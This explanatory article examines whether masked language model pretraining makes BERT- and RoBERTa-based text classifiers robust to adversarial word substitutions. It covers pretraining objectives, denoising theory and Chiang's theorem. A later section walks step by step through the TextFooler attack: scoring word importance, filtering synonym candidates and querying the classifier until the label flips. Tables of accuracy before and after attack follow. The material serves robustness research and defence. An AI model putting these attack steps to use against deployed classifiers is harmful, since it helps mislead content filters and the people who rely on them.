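# Does masked language model pretraining make text classifiers robust to word substitutions?

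## How masked language models are trained, and what a word substitution attack is

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. In the standard test case, it sorts film reviews into "positive" and "negative". Since 2018, many developers have built classifiers on masked language models, which are neural networks that learn to fill in hidden words in ordinary text before they learn to classify. The best known are Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa.

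One classifier built on BERT rates the line "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but rates it as negative with 100% confidence when "Perfect" is changed to "Spotless". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give this example in *TextAttack*, which introduces their software library for tests of this kind. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show that an even smaller change can have the same effect. A BERT classifier correctly rates "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but rates it as positive when "film" becomes "films".

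These failures seem odd given how BERT learned. It was trained largely to predict words from their context, billions of times over, and many researchers have inferred that it should therefore give the same answer when a near-synonym replaces a word. Whether they are right depends on fine details of both the training and the attacks.

### Pretraining: guessing hidden words

BERT reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words have their own tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". BERT represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs, and combines it with a vector for the token's position. The network's layers (12 in the smaller BERT, 24 in the larger) then repeatedly mix in information from the other tokens. The last layer outputs a contextual representation of each token,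 which is a vector that depends on the whole surrounding text. For example, "sharp" has the same initial token vector in "a sharp script" and "a sharp knife", but a different contextual representation in each.

The network learns these representations in pretraining, which uses large amounts of unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Because the text has no labels, the correct answers for the training task have to come from the text itself. In causal language modelling, the older method, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it cannot use the text to the right. BERT was designed to use the text on both sides. But if every token can draw on every other, then after a few layers a token's own identity leaks into the vector meant to predict it, and the prediction becomes trivial. BERT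 avoids this by hiding some tokens and predicting only those, a method called masked language modelling (MLM).

The notation here follows Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook. Let $x$ be the original sequence of tokens, $A(x)$ the set of positions selected for prediction, and $\bar{x}$ the sequence after corruption. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the loss that training drives down is

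$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \in A(x)} \log P_\theta(x_i \mid \bar{x})$$

The loss is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the original token at each selected position, adding these logarithms up and changing the sign. In the textbook's example, the sentence is "The early bird catches the worm", with "early" and "worm" hidden. If the model gave "early" a probability of 0.5 and "worm" 0.9, the loss would be 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. If it gave both words a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

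The sum includes only the selected positions, so BERT is not trained to reproduce the rest of the sentence, unlike older denoising autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct the entire clean input. BERT also predicts each selected word separately. Its prediction for "early" does not use its prediction for "worm", although the two words depend on each other in the proverb.

### What BERT does to the text

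BERT masks only some of the tokens it selects for prediction. It selects 15% of tokens at random, then replaces 80% of these with a special mask symbol, replaces 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary, and leaves 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token in all three cases. For example, if "hairy" is selected in "my dog is hairy", the input is usually "my dog is [MASK]", occasionally "my dog is apple", and occasionally the original sentence.

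BERT's longest input is 512 tokens, though to save computing time its designers ran 90% of the training steps on sequences of 128. The expected counts are these:

| | Share of all tokens | In 512 tokens | In 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for prediction | 15% | 77 | 19 |
| – replaced by the mask symbol | 12% | 61 | 15 |
| – replaced by a random token | 1.5% | 8 | 2 |
| – left unchanged | 1.5% | 8 | 2 |
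| Not selected | 85% | 435 | 109 |

The two 10% cases, random replacement and no change, are included because the mask symbol never occurs in the texts a finished classifier has to handle. A network that learned to react only to that symbol would be poorly prepared for those texts. Devlin and colleagues give a second reason, which the denoising argument relies on. Since nothing in the input marks which ordinary-looking tokens are wrong, the network has to keep a usable contextual representation of every token. They also note that random replacement affects only 1.5% of tokens and does not seem to harm the model's grasp of language. But this also means that BERT gets little practice with altered words. Only about one token in 67 is a wrong word, usually one unrelated to the original, such as "apple" for "hairy", and most of the training consists of filling visible gaps.

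BERT also had a second pretraining task, next sentence prediction: given two stretches of text, say whether the second really followed the first.

RoBERTa keeps BERT's design and 15% masking rate but changes the training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT was badly undertrained. They used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, trained for longer with much larger batches, and dropped next sentence prediction, which turned out not to help. They also chose new masks each time the model saw a text. The original BERT code made ten masked versions of each text in advance, so over 40 passes the model saw each version four times. Choosing new masks made little difference on its own, with accuracy on a set of film-review sentences going from 92.5% to 92.9%. Because so much changed at once, a difference in robustness between BERT and RoBERTa can't be attributed to any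 one of these changes.

According to *UltraBERT* (2026), recent encoders (the family of models to which BERT belongs) have new internals and far more training text but largely keep the BERT-era training objective, even though several studies favour masking more than 15% of tokens. *NeoBERT* (2025), however, masks 20% and always replaces them with the mask symbol. A set of Icelandic models in *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) starts at 30% and drops to 15% at the end of training. Always using the mask symbol matters more here than the percentage masked, because a model trained that way never has to recover a token from a wrong word put in its place. Results on BERT from 2019 therefore may not hold for encoders from 2025 or 2026.

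### Fine-tuning: from guessing words to labelling texts

Fine-tuning turns the pretrained network into a classifier. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input, and the final vector for that token, $h$, serves as a summary of the whole text. The developer removes the output layer that produced probabilities over the vocabulary and attaches a new and much smaller one, a matrix $W$ with one row per label:

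$$P(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}(W h)$$

The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training then continues on labelled examples, with $-\log P(y \mid x)$ as the loss. It normally adjusts every parameter in the network, though it is possible to freeze the pretrained part and train only $W$. This stage is much shorter than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four passes over the labelled data and report that each of their results takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

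The new loss contains no term for predicting masked words. If a shortcut such as "reviews containing *perfect* are positive" lowers the loss, training will reinforce it, regardless of how well the network could once predict a masked word in the same position.

### Three things people mean by robustness

The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robustness as how well a model trained on data from one distribution performs on data from another. This definition is broad enough to cover most of the literature, but researchers disagree about where the second distribution should come from.

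Natural distribution shift occurs without anyone tampering with the text. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews may be applied to restaurant reviews, reviews in another dialect, or reviews with more grammatical mistakes.

When someone alters the test texts, a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how they choose the alterations. Random noise swaps words without regard to the model, while a worst-case perturbation is chosen because it misleads that particular model. Suppose a review has a million permissible variants and the classifier gets ten of them wrong. It classifies a randomly chosen variant correctly 99.999% of the time, but it fails against an adversary who can find one of the ten.

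Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. Wang and colleagues describe the link between synthetic and natural shifts as underexplored in language, and cite work on image classifiers in which robustness to synthetic changes gave little or no robustness to natural ones. The question about masked language models is mostly about worst-case word substitution, so evidence on dialects or typing errors bears on it only indirectly.

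### The attack, formally

Take a text $x = (w_1, \dots, w_L)$ with correct label $y$, and a classifier $f$ that gets it right. For each position $i$ fix a set $S_i$ of permitted words, including $w_i$ itself. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define the permitted variants as every combination of these choices:

$$B(x) = \{(w'_1, \dots, w'_L) : w'_i \in S_i \text{ for every } i\}$$

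The classifier is robust at $x$ if it gives the label $y$ to every member of $B(x)$. A word substitution attack is a search for a counterexample, some $x'$ in $B(x)$ with $f(x') \neq y$.

An attack has to search $B(x)$ because the set is too large to check in full. A text of 20 words with five choices at each position has about 95 trillion variants, and for the IMDB film reviews, a standard test set, Jia and colleagues count a median of $10^{31}$. When an attack fails, the text may still have a counterexample that the search missed, so the share of texts that survive an attack is an upper limit on the share where the classifier is robust. Certified robustness gives a lower limit, because it counts only texts with a mathematical proof that no member of $B(x)$ changes the prediction.

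Morris and colleagues break an attack into four parts: a goal (usually to get any wrong label), a transformation that generates replacement words, constraints that rule out bad replacements, and a search method for choosing what to try next. Many attacks need no access to the network's internals. The attacker submits texts, reads the predicted label and its probability, and keeps the changes that make the correct label less probable.

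The constraints determine how much an attacker can do, and they differ between attacks. The definition in *SAFER* (2020), a method for certified robustness, caps the number of words the attacker can change. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set four limits so that they could compare defences on equal terms. Each word had at most 50 candidate replacements. The altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, measured by comparing vectors that a separate neural network produced from the two texts. The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in an IMDB review, which is about 13 and 21 words at their average lengths of 44 and 208 words. The number of queries to the classifier could not exceed 50 times the length of the text.

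None of these limits ensures that $y$ is still the correct label. The similarity score is only a proxy for that, and even a substitution that preserves meaning can change the label. Morris and colleagues, in their paper on re-evaluating adversarial examples, imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would do this. With film reviews, the usual worry is instead that a supposed synonym has changed the opinion, in which case the classifier may not have made an error.

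### Three numbers, and how to convert them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier gets right. Accuracy under attack, which some papers call after-attack accuracy, is the share it still gets right once the attack has done what it can. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack overturns. Any two of them give the third:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

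*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports that its attack, TextFooler, reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. Out of a thousand reviews, BERT classified 909 correctly before the attack and 136 afterwards. The attack overturned 773 of those 909 correct predictions, a success rate of 85%.

The denominator is the number of originally correct predictions, as in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020). *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that otherwise a model's ordinary mistakes get mixed up with its weakness under attack. Li and colleagues write that they divide by "all texts attempted", but their figures suggest that they use the same denominator. BERT's accuracy on news items falls from 94.5% to 19.1%, for which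 the formula above gives 79.8%. They report 79.6%, whereas dividing by every text in the test set would have given about 75%.

The measures can also rank two classifiers differently. Suppose one has a clean accuracy of 95% and another 80%, and both fall to 40% under attack. The attack success rate is 58% for the first and 50% for the second, so the second appears more robust by that measure even though both are equally accurate under attack. Accuracy under attack also shouldn't be compared with the accuracy of random guessing. Guessing gets half of film reviews right when there are two possible labels. BERT's 13.6% is far lower because the attacker can try many replacements on each review and needs only one to work.

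## The case that learning to restore masked words makes a model robust

People who expect a classifier built on BERT to withstand word substitutions usually start from a likeness between pretraining and an attack. Pretraining damages a text and trains the network to undo the damage. An attacker damages a text too, so a network with billions of rounds of practice at repair ought to be hard to mislead by changing a few words. Recovering an original from a corrupted version is called denoising, and the denoising argument, set out in full, has four premises:

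1. Masked language modelling trains a network on corrupted text, in which some tokens are missing or wrong.
2. To restore a token, the network has to draw on the tokens around it, so its contextual representations come to depend less on any single word.
3. A substituted word is a kind of corruption.
4. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained network, so the classifier inherits these representations.

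If all four are true, replacing a word or two should barely change the vector the classifier uses to predict the label, so the label should stay the same.

If pretraining hides "tedious" in the line "A dull script, a wooden cast and two tedious hours", the phrase "two ___ hours" alone would fit "full", "happy" or "long". But "dull" and "wooden" make a complaint much more likely, so a network that uses them gets a lower loss than one that uses only the neighbouring words. Over many such texts, training produces representations in which the vector at the missing word's position reflects the tone of the rest of the sentence. Suppose an attacker then replaces "tedious" with the milder "lengthy" after fine-tuning. A classifier that had learned only that "tedious" is negative would lose its evidence, but one that inherits BERT's representations still has "dull" and "wooden", both in their own positions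 and mixed into the vector for "lengthy", and should still rate the line as negative.

The example works because the line expresses the same opinion three times. A BERT classifier misclassified another line, "Perfect performance by the actor", when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect". The other four words would go just as well with "Terrible", so a model couldn't recover the reviewer's opinion from them, however good it was at restoring words. The argument should therefore hold better for long reviews, which repeat the opinion, than for single sentences.

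For a line as short as that one, a defender of the argument can appeal to the word itself. "Perfect" and "spotless" fill many of the same gaps, so a network trained to fill gaps should represent them similarly, and swapping them should change little. This draws on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words found in similar contexts have similar meanings. In *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits of Masked Language Model Pretraining*, Chiang and Yogatama (2023) concluded that such similarities only partly explain two known advantages of MLM, that it needs fewer labelled examples and generalises better. Sentiment poses a further difficulty because opposites share gaps too. For example, "Two ___ hours" takes "thrilling" as readily as "tedious".

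### Denoising autoencoders

The idea that repairing damaged inputs produces good representations comes from work on images ten years before BERT. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) wanted a way to prepare the layers of a deep network before training it on labels. They proposed that a good representation should hardly change when part of the input is destroyed. They reasoned that the stable structures in an image depend on many pixels at once, so they should be recoverable from only some of the pixels, just as people can recognise a half-hidden object.

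An autoencoder is a network that compresses or recodes its input and then reconstructs it. To make a denoising autoencoder, Vincent and colleagues took an image $x$, a vector of pixel values between 0 and 1, and set a randomly chosen fraction of them to zero. From the damaged image $\tilde{x}$ the network computes a representation $y$, and from $y$ a reconstruction $z$:

$$y = s(W\tilde{x} + b), \qquad z = s(W'y + b')$$

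Here $W$, $W'$, $b$ and $b'$ are the parameters, and the function $s$ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1. Training makes $z$ as close as possible to the undamaged $x$. An ordinary autoencoder with enough room in $y$ can succeed by copying its input and learn nothing, but a denoising autoencoder can't because its input is missing parts of $x$.

Vincent and colleagues also give a geometric description of the process. Real images occupy a thin region among all possible pixel combinations. Damage usually pushes an image out of that region, and the network learns to move it back, taking bigger steps when the image is further away. Much of the denoising argument's appeal comes from applying this picture to text, so that an attacker pushes a review slightly outside the region of ordinary text and the network moves it back.

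They trained three layers this way, one after another, and then fine-tuned the whole network on labelled images of digits and simple shapes. The error rate was lower than for the same kind of network pretrained on undamaged inputs, falling from 23.0% to 16.7% for digits on photographic backgrounds, and from 51.9% to 44.5% when the digits were also rotated. It fell on seven of the eight tasks, though on one of them by only 0.01 points. With more damage in training, individual units responded to larger structures spread over more pixels, which is good evidence that learning to repair damaged inputs makes a network rely on more of its input.

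The experiments are weaker evidence for robustness. Fine-tuning used undamaged images, and the test images came from the same source as the training images. The experiments did not measure whether damaging a test image would change the classifier's answer. On the task with the noisiest pictures, digits on a background of random pixels, the method had an error rate of 10.4%, against 6.7% for a rival design. The study shows that learning to repair inputs can improve accuracy on undamaged inputs, but not whether the resulting classifier resists tampering.

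BERT also differs from these networks in what its loss covers. Devlin and colleagues took their inspiration from the Cloze test of 1953, a fill-in-the-gap exercise, and BERT's loss covers only the masked tokens, whereas the autoencoder's covers every pixel, damaged or not. BERT's loss therefore does not directly penalise shifts in the other tokens' representations when a neighbouring word changes.

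The classifier reads the vector of the special token at the start of the text, which BERT trained through next sentence prediction. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until after fine-tuning. RoBERTa dropped next sentence prediction, so no pretraining loss uses the vector directly. Any resistance to word substitutions that the classifier inherits from masked-word pretraining has to reach it through the other tokens.

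Another difference is that BERT's mask symbol marks most of the corrupted words, whereas the autoencoder had to repair corrupted pixels that were unmarked, since a zeroed pixel looks just like a black one.

### Masked diffusion, and how well BERT restores text

Text generators of a newer kind extend BERT's training task. A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of mask symbols and fills in a few at a time until it has a complete text. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, explain that its training is BERT's with a random masking rate. For each training text $x$, the procedure draws a rate $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$, which gives a partly masked text $z_t$. Training then maximises

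$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim U[0,1]}\; \mathbb{E}_{z_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\,\log p_\theta(x \mid z_t)\right]$$

The negative logarithm is the BERT loss, and the outer average is over all masking rates. Fixing $t$ at 0.15 recovers BERT's objective, except that BERT replaces some tokens at random and leaves others unchanged. The factor $1/t$ keeps heavily masked texts from dominating. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 15% masks about 15 tokens, each with a weight of 6.7, and a rate of 60% masks about 60, each with a weight of 1.7, so the total weight is about 100 in both cases.

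If practice at restoring words makes a model robust, masked diffusion models should benefit more than BERT, because they have trained on texts with anywhere from one word to every word masked. They are also far larger. The largest LLaDA model has 100 billion parameters, whereas the larger BERT has 340 million. But their training has the same main limitation as BERT's in preparing a model for an attack. In plain masked diffusion, a mask marks every missing word, and Kuleshov and colleagues note that training includes no examples of revising a word that is already there.

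Uniform-state diffusion, the main alternative, replaces tokens with random words from the vocabulary, so the network has to work out which words are wrong and can change any of them later. Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma Diffusion works this way. This training is closer to a substitution attack than almost anything in BERT's, although the wrong words are still random.

In *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, Amador Díaz López (2026) measured how well ordinary BERT restores text without further training. He hid some of the tokens in 256 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each and had the smaller BERT fill them in over up to 16 passes. In each pass, the model predicted every remaining gap, and the procedure kept the predictions with the highest probability as context for the next pass.

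| Share of tokens hidden | Share of hidden tokens restored exactly |
|---|---|
| 15% | 61.0% |
| 30% | 50.1% |
| 45% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 24.4% |
| 75% | 12.6% |
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 1.9% |

This supports the claim that BERT has learned to use context, since its success falls steadily as the context disappears. But it is hard to infer robustness from the 61%. A guess of "boring" counts as a failure where the original had "tedious", even though either word would do for a sentiment classifier. The figure also includes commas and words like "the", which are easy to guess and which an attacker has little reason to change. And in every case a mask symbol showed BERT where the gaps were.

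Amador Díaz López then tested whether the ability to restore words was enough to perform a task. He gave BERT multiple-choice questions with the answer masked. It answered 11.0% correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 4.2% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, but most of BERT's outputs matched none of the options. After training on about 100,000 examples with the same masked-word objective, BERT scored 28.2% and 24.6%, roughly the level of guessing. The larger version of RoBERTa reached 44.2% and 33.8% with the same training.

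One of his results concerns whether a fine-tuned model keeps the ability to restore words. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for reading comprehension scored 49.0% on ARC-Easy with its own output layer. When he replaced that layer with RoBERTa's original word-predicting layer, the model scored 0.4%. He attributes the failure at least partly to the two parts not having been trained together. Further training brought the score to 41.8%. So the fine-tuned network had kept some of what it needed to fill gaps, but its representations no longer fitted the layer that turns them into words.

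### Chiang's theorem

The most careful version of the argument concerns a narrower problem. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, asked why pretrained models rely less on spurious features, which are cues that correlate with a label in the training data but aren't a reason for it. In the datasets used to train hate speech detectors, posts that mention gay people or women are often hateful. A classifier trained on this data may learn to flag the mention itself, and so flag harmless posts too. Chiang proposes that the cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on a few simple features and neglect more complicated ones. Whether a post contains the word "gay" is a much simpler feature than what the post says about gay people.

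Let $X_1$ be the spurious word, $X_2$ its context and $Y$ the label. Chiang assumes that:

- a text can be split into $X_1$ and $X_2$;
- $X_1$ predicts $Y$ with high accuracy, but not perfectly;
- $X_2$ determines $Y$ completely.

Pretraining adds a third quantity, the distribution of the word given its context:

$$\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2)$$

This is a list of probabilities, one for each word that could fill the position. A masked language model estimates these probabilities when it predicts a hidden $X_1$, and Chiang assumes in the proofs that the estimate is perfect.

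The first claim is that $\Pi$ is at least as informative about the label as the word is:

$$I(\Pi; Y) \ge I(X_1; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The result holds because $\Pi$ contains everything the context reveals about the word. Once $\Pi$ is fixed, the context and the word are therefore independent. The label depends only on the context, so it is also independent of the word once $\Pi$ is fixed. Any information the word shares with the label must then be in $\Pi$.

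An informative feature is no help if the network finds it too hard to use, which is why Chiang needs a second claim, that learning from $\Pi$ is at least as simple as learning from the word. Counting how often each word goes with each label gives $P(y \mid x_1)$, the best classifier that uses the word alone. Chiang builds a competitor by averaging those same probabilities over the words that the context makes likely:

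$$h(y \mid \Pi) = \sum_{x_1} P(y \mid x_1)\,\Pi(x_1)$$

This classifier is linear in $\Pi$, its error shrinks as fast with more labelled examples, and its expected loss is never higher.

A simple example illustrates both claims. Suppose film reviews come in four equally common forms, each with a gap that holds either "sequel" or "debut", and sequels tend to get bad reviews.

| Context | Label | Chance of "sequel" ($\Pi$) | Probability of "negative" computed from $\Pi$ |
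|---|---|---|---|
| "a tired, lazy ___" | negative | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| "a dull ___" | negative | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| "a funny ___" | positive | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| "a fresh, clever ___" | positive | 0.1 | 0.26 |

"Sequel" appears in 80% of the negative reviews and 20% of the positive ones. A classifier that uses only this word is right 80% of the time, and the word carries 0.28 bits of information about the label. The last column is $0.8\,\Pi + 0.2\,(1-\Pi)$, where $\Pi$ is the chance of "sequel". A classifier that uses this value is always right, because the value is above one half for both negative contexts and below it for both positive ones. $\Pi$ therefore carries the full 1 bit. The average loss also falls from 0.72 bits to 0.56.

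If "a dull sequel" is changed to "a dull debut", the classifier that uses the word switches to "positive". The classifier that uses $\Pi$ gives the same answer as before, because $\Pi$ comes from the context alone. This is a small example of the denoising argument, which is sound within its assumptions.

Chiang first tried the idea on artificial data. The label depended on which of up to 500 positions in a vector was switched on, and an extra feature served as a shortcut that predicted the label correctly at least 96% of the time. A two-layer network needed 1,953 training steps on average to stop relying on the shortcut and reach perfect accuracy. After pretraining to predict the shortcut feature from the rest of the input, it needed 857. With only 50 positions, the reduction was much smaller, from 691 steps to 614. When the shortcut was made much less reliable, pretraining did not clearly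 reduce the number of steps at 500 positions (392 without it, 407 with it).

The experiments on real text covered two tasks, detecting hate speech and recognising names of people, places and organisations. In the second task, the misleading feature was the name itself, since a model can memorise the names in its training data instead of learning how names are used. Chiang pretrained small models on each task's own texts and varied which words could be masked. One version never masked the misleading words. Another removed the same number of masks, on average, from words chosen at random, so that both versions were trained to restore about the same number of words.

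| Pretraining | Score (F1) on names not seen in training | Harmless posts with identity words wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 46.3% |
| Misleading words never masked | 53.2 | 32.5% |
| Same number of masks removed at random | 56.5 | 25.7% |

F1 combines the share of names that a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Masking the misleading words helped on both tasks, which is consistent with the theorem, but most of the gain from pretraining occurred without it. Of the 20.6-point fall in wrongly flagged posts, 13.8 points came even when training never masked an identity word. For names, 14.5 points of the 17.8-point gain in F1 came without masking the misleading words. Something other than learning to predict those words must therefore account for most of the improvement.

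Chiang also tried replacing the misleading words with an "unknown" symbol before pretraining. This version wrongly flagged the fewest posts, 21.7%. But its score on the ordinary test of names dropped to 69.8, compared with 72.7 for the version with masks removed at random, so words that mislead a classifier can also carry useful information.

Chiang acknowledges that the theorem's setting differs from that of a real classifier. A fine-tuned model is not given $\Pi$. It reads the whole text with nothing masked, and it is a conjecture that its representations still contain the information in $\Pi$. $\Pi$ for the spurious word is also not guaranteed to be the most informative feature available. The network can also predict every other word in the text, and if it uses the spurious word to do so, those predictions reintroduce the shortcut.

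The theorem concerns misleading correlations between words and labels, not an attacker's substitutions. It guarantees average performance over texts drawn from a fixed distribution, whereas an attacker looks for a single variant that fails. It also assumes that the word is redundant once the context is known. Chiang shows that the first claim can hold even when the context doesn't fully determine the label, for example when the context influences both the word and the label, but even then the word adds no information about the label beyond what the context provides. In a film review, the words that attackers most want to change are ones like "perfect", which often state the reviewer's opinion. In "Perfect performance by the actor", the distribution of words that could fill the first position gives almost no evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film.

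### Why surveys credit pretraining

Surveys tend to give a looser explanation. Wang and colleagues list pretraining among the effective ways to improve performance on unfamiliar data. They suggest that a self-supervised objective, which takes its answers from the text itself, and large, varied training data may together help a model generalise from the few labelled examples that go against a spurious correlation. This explanation doesn't single out masking, since causal language modelling is self-supervised too. Wang and colleagues also mention work that traces failures on unfamiliar data and failures under attack to the same cause, reliance on spurious features. Because of that link, people can cite evidence about spurious correlations in a debate about attacks.

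Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) provide much of the explanation in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They studied two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Pretrained models did better on the difficult examples because they learned from a small number of counterexamples in the labelled data. Where counterexamples were scarce, pretrained models did as poorly as models trained from scratch.

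This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the denoising argument. If pretraining by itself made representations depend less on single words, some of the advantage should remain when the labelled data contain almost no counterexamples. Chiang's result fits more easily. He proves that the context-based feature is no harder to learn from, but notes that this can't guarantee a network will rely on it rather than on single words. When a word gives the right label on nearly every training example, a network that relies on the word has little loss left to reduce, so further training does little to change it. A classifier trained on film reviews in which "perfect" is nearly always sincere would be in this position.

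### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, three comparisons should come out a certain way, and researchers have since tested them.

A pretrained classifier should keep more of its accuracy under attack than one with the same architecture trained from random parameters. This prediction is the easiest to satisfy and the least informative, because a pretrained network has been trained on billions of words and might do better for that reason alone, whatever the pretraining task.

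Comparing masked with causal language modelling is a more direct test. A causal model also learns to predict words from context, but its training input is always intact. If robustness comes from practice on damaged text, MLM should produce the more robust classifier when the architecture, size and pretraining text are the same. If the two classifiers are equally robust, the benefit comes from language modelling in general, not from the similarity between masks and attacks.

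The kind of damage used in pretraining should also matter. Mask symbols least resemble an attacker's substitutions, followed by random words, plausible alternatives and near-synonyms, so robustness should improve in that order. Devlin and colleagues had models that could have tested the first step, from mask symbols to random words. Besides standard BERT, they pretrained one version with every selected token replaced by the mask symbol and another with every selected token replaced by a random word. On an unaltered test of whether one sentence follows from another, the random-word version scored 83.6%, less than a point below the mask-only version (84.3%) and standard BERT (84.2%). They did not report either version's accuracy on text with substituted words.

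## The case from attacks: fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa fail on chosen synonyms

In 2019, Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler, an attack that looks for near-synonyms that change a classifier's answer, on classifiers built on BERT and two older kinds of network. BERT kept more of its accuracy than the older networks did, as expected from the denoising argument, but it still got most of the altered texts wrong.

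### TextFooler on one sentence

TextFooler needs only the probabilities a classifier gives each label. One line it altered comes from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads words in order and keeps a memory of the earlier ones, and it correctly rated the original line as negative. TextFooler uses the same procedure on BERT.

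The attack first works out which words the classifier relies on. It deletes each of the 12 words in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If $F_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the importance of that word is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

If deleting the word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the full line, 0.80 without "totally" and 0.40 without "contrived". Then "totally" scores 0.15, and "contrived" scores 1.10, which is 0.55 for the fall in "negative" plus 0.55 for the rise in "positive". TextFooler sorts the words by score and drops function words such as "the" and "from".

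It then tries to replace the remaining words, starting with the highest score:

1. It takes up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, leaving out any with a cosine similarity below 0.7. These vectors are specially adjusted for finding synonyms, since ordinary ones often place opposites close together.
2. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and removes those that push the sentence-similarity score below a threshold.
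4. It submits the sentences that are left. If any of them changes the label, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the word that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and moves on to the next word.

The line ended up as "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality", which the LSTM rated as positive.

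This search tests very few of the permitted variants. Excluding function words leaves eight words, each of which can be kept or replaced with one of 50 candidates, giving about 46 trillion combinations. TextFooler submits at most 413 texts: the original, 12 with one word deleted, and 50 for each of the eight words. It never reconsiders an earlier replacement.

TextFooler's sentence-similarity filter affects which words it substitutes more than how often the attack succeeds. In the line "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the filter and with "mise" when it didn't. Removing the filter lowered BERT's accuracy under attack only from 13.6% to 11.2% on full-length IMDB reviews, but from 11.5% to 6.2% on single review sentences.

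### BERT beside older networks

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts for each task. Besides the LSTM and the smaller BERT, they tested a convolutional network (CNN), which scans a text for informative phrases of three to five words. The LSTM and the CNN started from word vectors trained on six billion tokens, so they had some pretraining, but they learned everything else from the labelled examples. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the attack.

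| Task (average length in words) | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, MR (20) | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 |
| Full film reviews, IMDB (215) | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| Business reviews, Yelp (152) | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 |
| News topics, AG News (43) | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |
| Real or fake news (885) | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 |

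One argument that pretraining makes classifiers robust is that BERT has the highest accuracy under attack in every row, while the older networks get almost every IMDB review wrong. On IMDB, TextFooler also had to change more words per review to fool BERT than to fool the LSTM (about 13 versus 11) and make more queries (1,134 versus 666 on average).

A sceptic can reply that the attack overturned at least 80% of BERT's correct predictions in every row. The extra queries matter if a service limits or charges for them, but otherwise they only take the attacker some computer time. The two sides agree on the numbers but disagree about what counts as robust. These results support the claim that BERT is harder to fool than an LSTM. The denoising argument is for a stronger claim, that replacing a few words should barely change what the classifier computes.

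The fake news result is weaker evidence of BERT's robustness than it looks. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake to all three networks, and much harder to do the reverse. Articles therefore survive the attack largely because of the task, and BERT leads the LSTM by only three points.

BERT's advantage disappears on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, where the classifier has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first. BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. Two older networks built for this task, ESIM and InferSent, fell to 5.1% and 3.5%. The attack needed 57 to 60 queries per pair for all three. In one pair, the first sentence describes boys in soccer uniforms and the second reads "The boys are in band uniforms." Changing "uniforms" to "garment" changed BERT's answer. The second sentences average only eight words, so there is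 little context to make up for a changed word.

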